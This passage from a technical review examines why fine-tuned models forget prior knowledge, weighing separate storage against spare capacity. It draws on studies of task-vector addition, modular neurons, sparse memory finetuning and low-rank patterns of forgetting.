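The drift of absent tokens is also hard to reconcile with both main explanations of why large models forget little. Every token has its own output row, and Korean text doesn't need the rows for English words. In that sense their storage is about as separate as it could be, yet training still changes those rows. The model also had spare capacity, since Qwen learned Korean slightly better with more than a fifth of its weights frozen. At least this part of the forgetting came from the optimizer, and neither a better arrangement of knowledge nor a larger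 model would obviously prevent it.

The rest of the forgetting is harder to trace to particular layers. In the body, the weights that most reduced forgetting when frozen were usually also the ones the model needed to learn Korean. This would be expected if both languages were superposed in the same weights, but the freezing tests can't confirm it, because a model that learns less Korean would probably forget less English wherever the languages were stored.

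## Tests that tell separate storage from spare capacity

An experiment has to vary either storage separation or spare capacity while holding the other fixed to show which one protects old knowledge. If separation protects it, models with less overlap between old and new material should forget less than other models equally close to saturation. If spare capacity protects it, models with more of it should forget less than other models with the same overlap.

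Two experiments described earlier each nearly carry out half of this test. Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap within a single model by changing the names of invented places, though their result could also be explained by the model losing access to old facts. Marek and colleagues varied spare capacity through model size and the length of pretraining, but they did not measure overlap, which may also have changed.

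In the linear memory, extra unused directions make no difference to plain training if the correction and the overlap stay the same, but they make a better update possible. Suppose a new input b overlaps with an old input a by 0.8. The part of b at right angles to a then has length 0.6. An update that acts only on that part can supply the whole correction without changing the answer for a, though it has to be 1.67 times as large as the ordinary update. No such update exists once old items use every direction.

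When overlap is equal, spare capacity should help most with replay, because replay can guide training toward the better update. Lower overlap at equal saturation should help most in plain fine-tuning, where nothing else keeps the update away from old knowledge. The studies below don't vary overlap and saturation independently, but they either look for separate storage in the weights and neurons or build it in.

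### Adding updates from separate tasks

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, added up the weight changes, and checked whether they interfered. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights and τₜ for the change that fine-tuning on task t makes to them, known as a task vector. The combined model has the weights

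θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …,

where each α scales one update. The model has weight disentanglement if

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for inputs x from task t, and f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) for inputs from none of the tasks.

Each update then changes the model's behaviour only on its own task's inputs. To measure how far a model falls short of this with two tasks, the researchers find the share of each task's predictions that change when the other task's update is added, and sum the two shares to get the disentanglement error. For example, if the update for traffic signs changes 5% of the predictions about cars, and the update for cars changes 12% of those about signs, the error is 0.17.

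They used three versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and eight tasks, including cars, textures, satellite images and house numbers. They then repeated the experiment with networks of the same design that started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks:

| Network | Pretrained, before fine-tuning | Pretrained, all eight updates added | Random start, one update | Random start, all eight updates added |
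|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 48.4% | 71.4% | 48.5% | 5.5% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 55.2% | 75.5% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 64.4% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 4.8% |

The combined pretrained models kept 77% to 89% of the accuracy that separate fine-tuned models reached. Networks that started from random weights learned single tasks moderately well in the two smaller sizes, but adding their updates together lowered their accuracy to about what it was before training.

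This is strong evidence that pretraining makes updates interfere less, and that spare capacity alone doesn't prevent interference. A network with random weights has no stored knowledge to preserve, so it has at least as much spare capacity as a pretrained network of the same size.

The two kinds of network also differed in how much they had to learn. A pretrained network may need only small corrections, while one that starts from random weights has to build all its features. This matters because disentanglement holds only near the starting weights, and in CLIP the error rose once the researchers scaled the updates beyond their original size. Both kinds of network used the same learning rate and number of steps, which limits how far the weights can move but doesn't make the distances equal.

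The experiment isn't quite a test of forgetting either, because each update came from the same starting point. In sequential fine-tuning, the second task's gradient depends on what the first task changed. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues came closer to testing the loss of pretrained abilities in a second experiment, where they subtracted a task's update to make the model worse at that task. They scaled the update so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a broad set of photographs. In the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.

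Larger CLIP models were more disentangled, which both accounts predict. The researchers suggest that each weight in a larger model has to change less, so the model behaves more like a linear one. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the smallest model did raise its accuracy with all eight updates added, from 71.4% to 76.5%. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) found some disentanglement with every pretraining method it tested, and the most in CLIP. But CLIP was also pretrained at very large scale, so its pretraining method may not be the reason.

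*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that using different internal features for different tasks produces disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. Training that encouraged orthogonality improved task addition. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show how much of this feature specialization ordinary pretraining provides.

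### Adding updates in language models

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found a region of low disentanglement error in the language model T5, using film-review sentiment and question answering as the tasks. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) ran a more detailed test in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, using language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They predict the token scores of a model with two updates by adding the changes that each update makes on its own. If one update raises a token's score from 1 to 3 and the other raises it from 1 to 2, the predicted score is 4. Their interaction ratio compares how far the model's actual scores are from this prediction with how far they are from the original model's scores.

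They first rescaled the updates to equal length. On code prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B's ratio was 6.0 percentage points higher for code combined with safety training than for code combined with mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. They also predicted which pairs involving two new tasks would interact more, and all eight predictions were correct.

The model and the size of the updates were the same in each comparison, so a lack of spare capacity doesn't readily explain these differences. Separate storage explains them better, but only if the degree of separation varies with the tasks and the input rather than being a general property of the model. The ratio also depends on the prompt format. When Zhu and colleagues put the code prompts into the instruction template used in fine-tuning, the difference between the pairs fell from 6.9 points to 0.3. They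 attribute the drop to a change in the ratio's denominator, not in the interaction itself. Two updates can also fail to add up exactly without making the model worse at either task.

### Neurons with special functions

If pretraining separates what a model stores, different abilities might depend on different neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward block is one row of the expanding matrix and the matching column of the shrinking matrix. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 small classification problems about word senses, facts and language tasks.

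They divided the neurons of each layer into 16 groups and looked for groups that contained more of the best-predicting neurons than chance would allow. These are the shares of groups in T5 that qualified:

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Pretrained, groups of related neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

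The first two rows use the same kind of grouping, so the difference between them comes from pretraining. But pretraining also increased the overlap between neurons for facts and neurons for tasks, so specialized neurons aren't always exclusive to one function.

When Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3% of T5's groups, chosen for their role in four tasks, average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, close to chance. The noise also lowered performance on five other tasks. The groups therefore matter for language tasks in general, and the result doesn't show that T5 stores each task separately.

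A test on Switch Transformer, which has separate groups of neurons built in, gives some support to the spare-capacity explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a set of language tasks while preventing it from using the specialized groups in its last four layers. Its average score was 72.8, compared with 73.2 without this restriction. The other groups evidently had enough capacity to learn the tasks, or already contained much of what the tasks required. When the model could use only the specialized groups, it scored 74.5.

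### What modules separate

More recent work suggests that the separation between neurons depends heavily on which categories of text are compared. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 feed-forward neurons in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They first compared each neuron's average activation across English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had more than 60% of their total activation in one of these categories. When they compared four groups of academic subjects instead, no neuron passed that threshold, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time.

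They then switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, loss in the targeted domain rose on average by 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than with random neurons, while the effect on other domains was close to zero. For academic subjects, the damage was at most 2.4 times as large in the targeted subject group as in the others.

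Armstrong and colleagues conclude that modules form where the training text used different tokens. That would limit how much separation could protect a model from forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, since legal and medical texts in English share most of their vocabulary. The boundaries between modules also don't match the usual names of tasks. Switching off the neurons selective for code lowered accuracy on mathematics word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons.

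Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found finer divisions in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. (Pengrui Han is not the Han who studied the output embeddings.) They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they made pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference.

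Researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from an alternative prompt, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had only a broad division between language and everything else. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and older, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining as well as a comparison with random weights would.

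The two studies may be compatible. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on an answer, while Armstrong and colleagues selected them by how active they were. A neuron can be active on every academic subject and still affect the answer in only some kinds of reasoning.

These results favour separate storage, but they are only moderate evidence about forgetting, because the researchers switched neurons off instead of training the model on something new. Fine-tuning can change the weights of many neurons that a task hardly depends on. Languages are the clearest case of separate neurons, yet training on Korean caused some of the worst losses in English in the previous section. Those experiments used different models and languages from the ones here, but separate neurons in the feed-forward blocks would not stop drift in the output embeddings, which all languages share.

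### Storage made separate by design

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built separate storage into a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Before pretraining, they replaced the feed-forward block in one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which contributes to the output. For each token, the model runs four lookups in parallel, each retrieving the 32 slots whose keys match best.

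During fine-tuning, they froze everything except the values of a few slots, which they chose again for every batch. The rule comes from document search, where it finds words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere:

score = (share of the batch's lookups that use the slot) × log((B + 1) / (n + 1)).

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of general text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the lookups in the new batch but appears in all 1,000 general batches scores zero. Another slot that accounts for only 0.1% of the lookups but appears in just 9 general batches scores 0.001 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.0046, so training updates that slot first.

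The model was taught 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 500 slots updated per batch, and tested on other questions from the NaturalQuestions benchmark. At the same level of learning, its score fell by 11% with sparse updates, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. When the model learned from Wikipedia documents instead, all three methods performed equally well on the new material, and sparse updates again caused much less forgetting.

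This comparison changes several things at once. The sparse method used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while LoRA and full fine-tuning used AdamW. Sparse updates still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. With SGD, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less but never learned as much. The sparse method also leaves the output embeddings frozen, which by itself can reduce forgetting. The memory model began with a higher score because it had kept more knowledge from pretraining.

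Comparisons that use only the memory model come closest to the test at equal saturation. Lin and colleagues updated the same number of slots but chose those the new batch used most, ignoring how often general text used them. With enough slots, the model learned about as much but forgot more. It also forgot more when they kept the scoring rule but calculated n from the trivia questions instead of general text. The model had the same amount of room each time, and it forgot less when the updates avoided slots used by old material.

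Fine-tuning all the weights of the model with the large memory raised its loss on school mathematics to 3.87, whereas with sparse updates the loss stayed below 1.5. Updating every slot that the new batch used also caused more forgetting than the selective rule did. Separate slots therefore help only if training avoids changing the ones that old knowledge depends on.

This is strong evidence that enforced separation reduces forgetting, but much weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining provides such separation, since the researchers had to add the selection rule themselves. The rule also confounds avoiding overlap with using spare capacity, because general text may rarely use slots that contain little. Erasing the chosen slots before fine-tuning would show how much old knowledge they held.

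Later work extends the method to models pretrained without a memory. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gained 2.5 points on medical exam questions and stayed within about 1 point of its original results on two tests of forgetting. Models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning forgot more but also learned more, so part of the advantage may come from learning less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting, and finds that a different rule for choosing slots preserves more of the original performance when the new data give only a weak training signal.

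### Which documents a model forgets

If a model stored each item separately, different new tasks should damage different old items. Jin and Ren (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* by fine-tuning separate copies of a model on different tasks. For OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they used 85 tasks and measured the change in loss on about 140,000 pieces of pretraining text. The results form a table with one row per task and one column per text.

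A small invented example shows two patterns such a table could have. The numbers are rises in loss on three old documents, A, B and C:

| New task | Shared damage: A | B | C | Separate damage: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Translating | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Answering questions | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the left half of the table, every task damages the documents in the same proportions, and translating does twice as much harm as summarizing. Each entry is one number for the task multiplied by one number for the document, so this half has rank one. In the right half, knowing which documents one task damages doesn't help predict which ones another will damage. This half has rank three, the highest possible for three tasks.

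The real tables were much closer to the pattern on the left. A rank-one approximation explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, and a rank-three approximation explained more than 69%, although a table with 85 rows could have rank 85. For the Pythia and MPT models, with 19 tasks, a rank-three approximation explained more than 88%. A few shared patterns of damage therefore account for most of what these models forget.

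This is evidence against item-by-item separation, but it doesn't show that the models are full. If all new learning displaced old knowledge from a common store, the damage from each task might depend mainly on how much the model had to store for it, and the table would have low rank. But fragile weights, like those in the random-noise experiments, could produce the same pattern. Drift in the output embeddings of rare tokens could too, by harming the same documents after many different tasks.

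All the tasks came from collections of instructions and answers, so part of the shared damage may be a general shift from continuing documents to answering requests. A low rank may also partly reflect general damage from large updates. In OLMo-7B, raising the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.000005 increased the share explained at rank three from 75% to 96%, along with much more forgetting. But the pattern persisted at a lower rate, where rank three still explained 77%.

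Jin and Ren also tried to use the similarity between tasks and documents to predict which documents the model would forget after learning each task. Similarity in wording, final-layer activations and gradients each had a correlation with forgetting below 0.1 in size. This is a problem for any simple version of the overlap account, but it doesn't rule out overlap in earlier layers or differences in overlap that the activations' common direction hides. A prediction from the slope of the old loss also failed, which is less surprising if that slope is close to zero.

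The table of forgetting caused by other tasks, combined with measured forgetting on just 30 documents, predicted forgetting on the remaining documents more accurately than a model trained on the texts' content. Replaying the documents most at risk then reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones.

Damage may become more specific in better models. A rank-three approximation explained less of the variation in the newer OLMo2 family than in Pythia, and less in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. In a small experiment, Jin and Ren pretrained networks on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on new rotations. A rank-one approximation explained only about half of the variation when the new angles fell within that range, but more than 80% when they fell outside it, where the networks also forgot more. Broad pretraining may therefore make damage more specific to the new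 task, as the separation view predicts. However, OLMo-7B forgot more on average than OLMo-1B, so more specific damage isn't always smaller.
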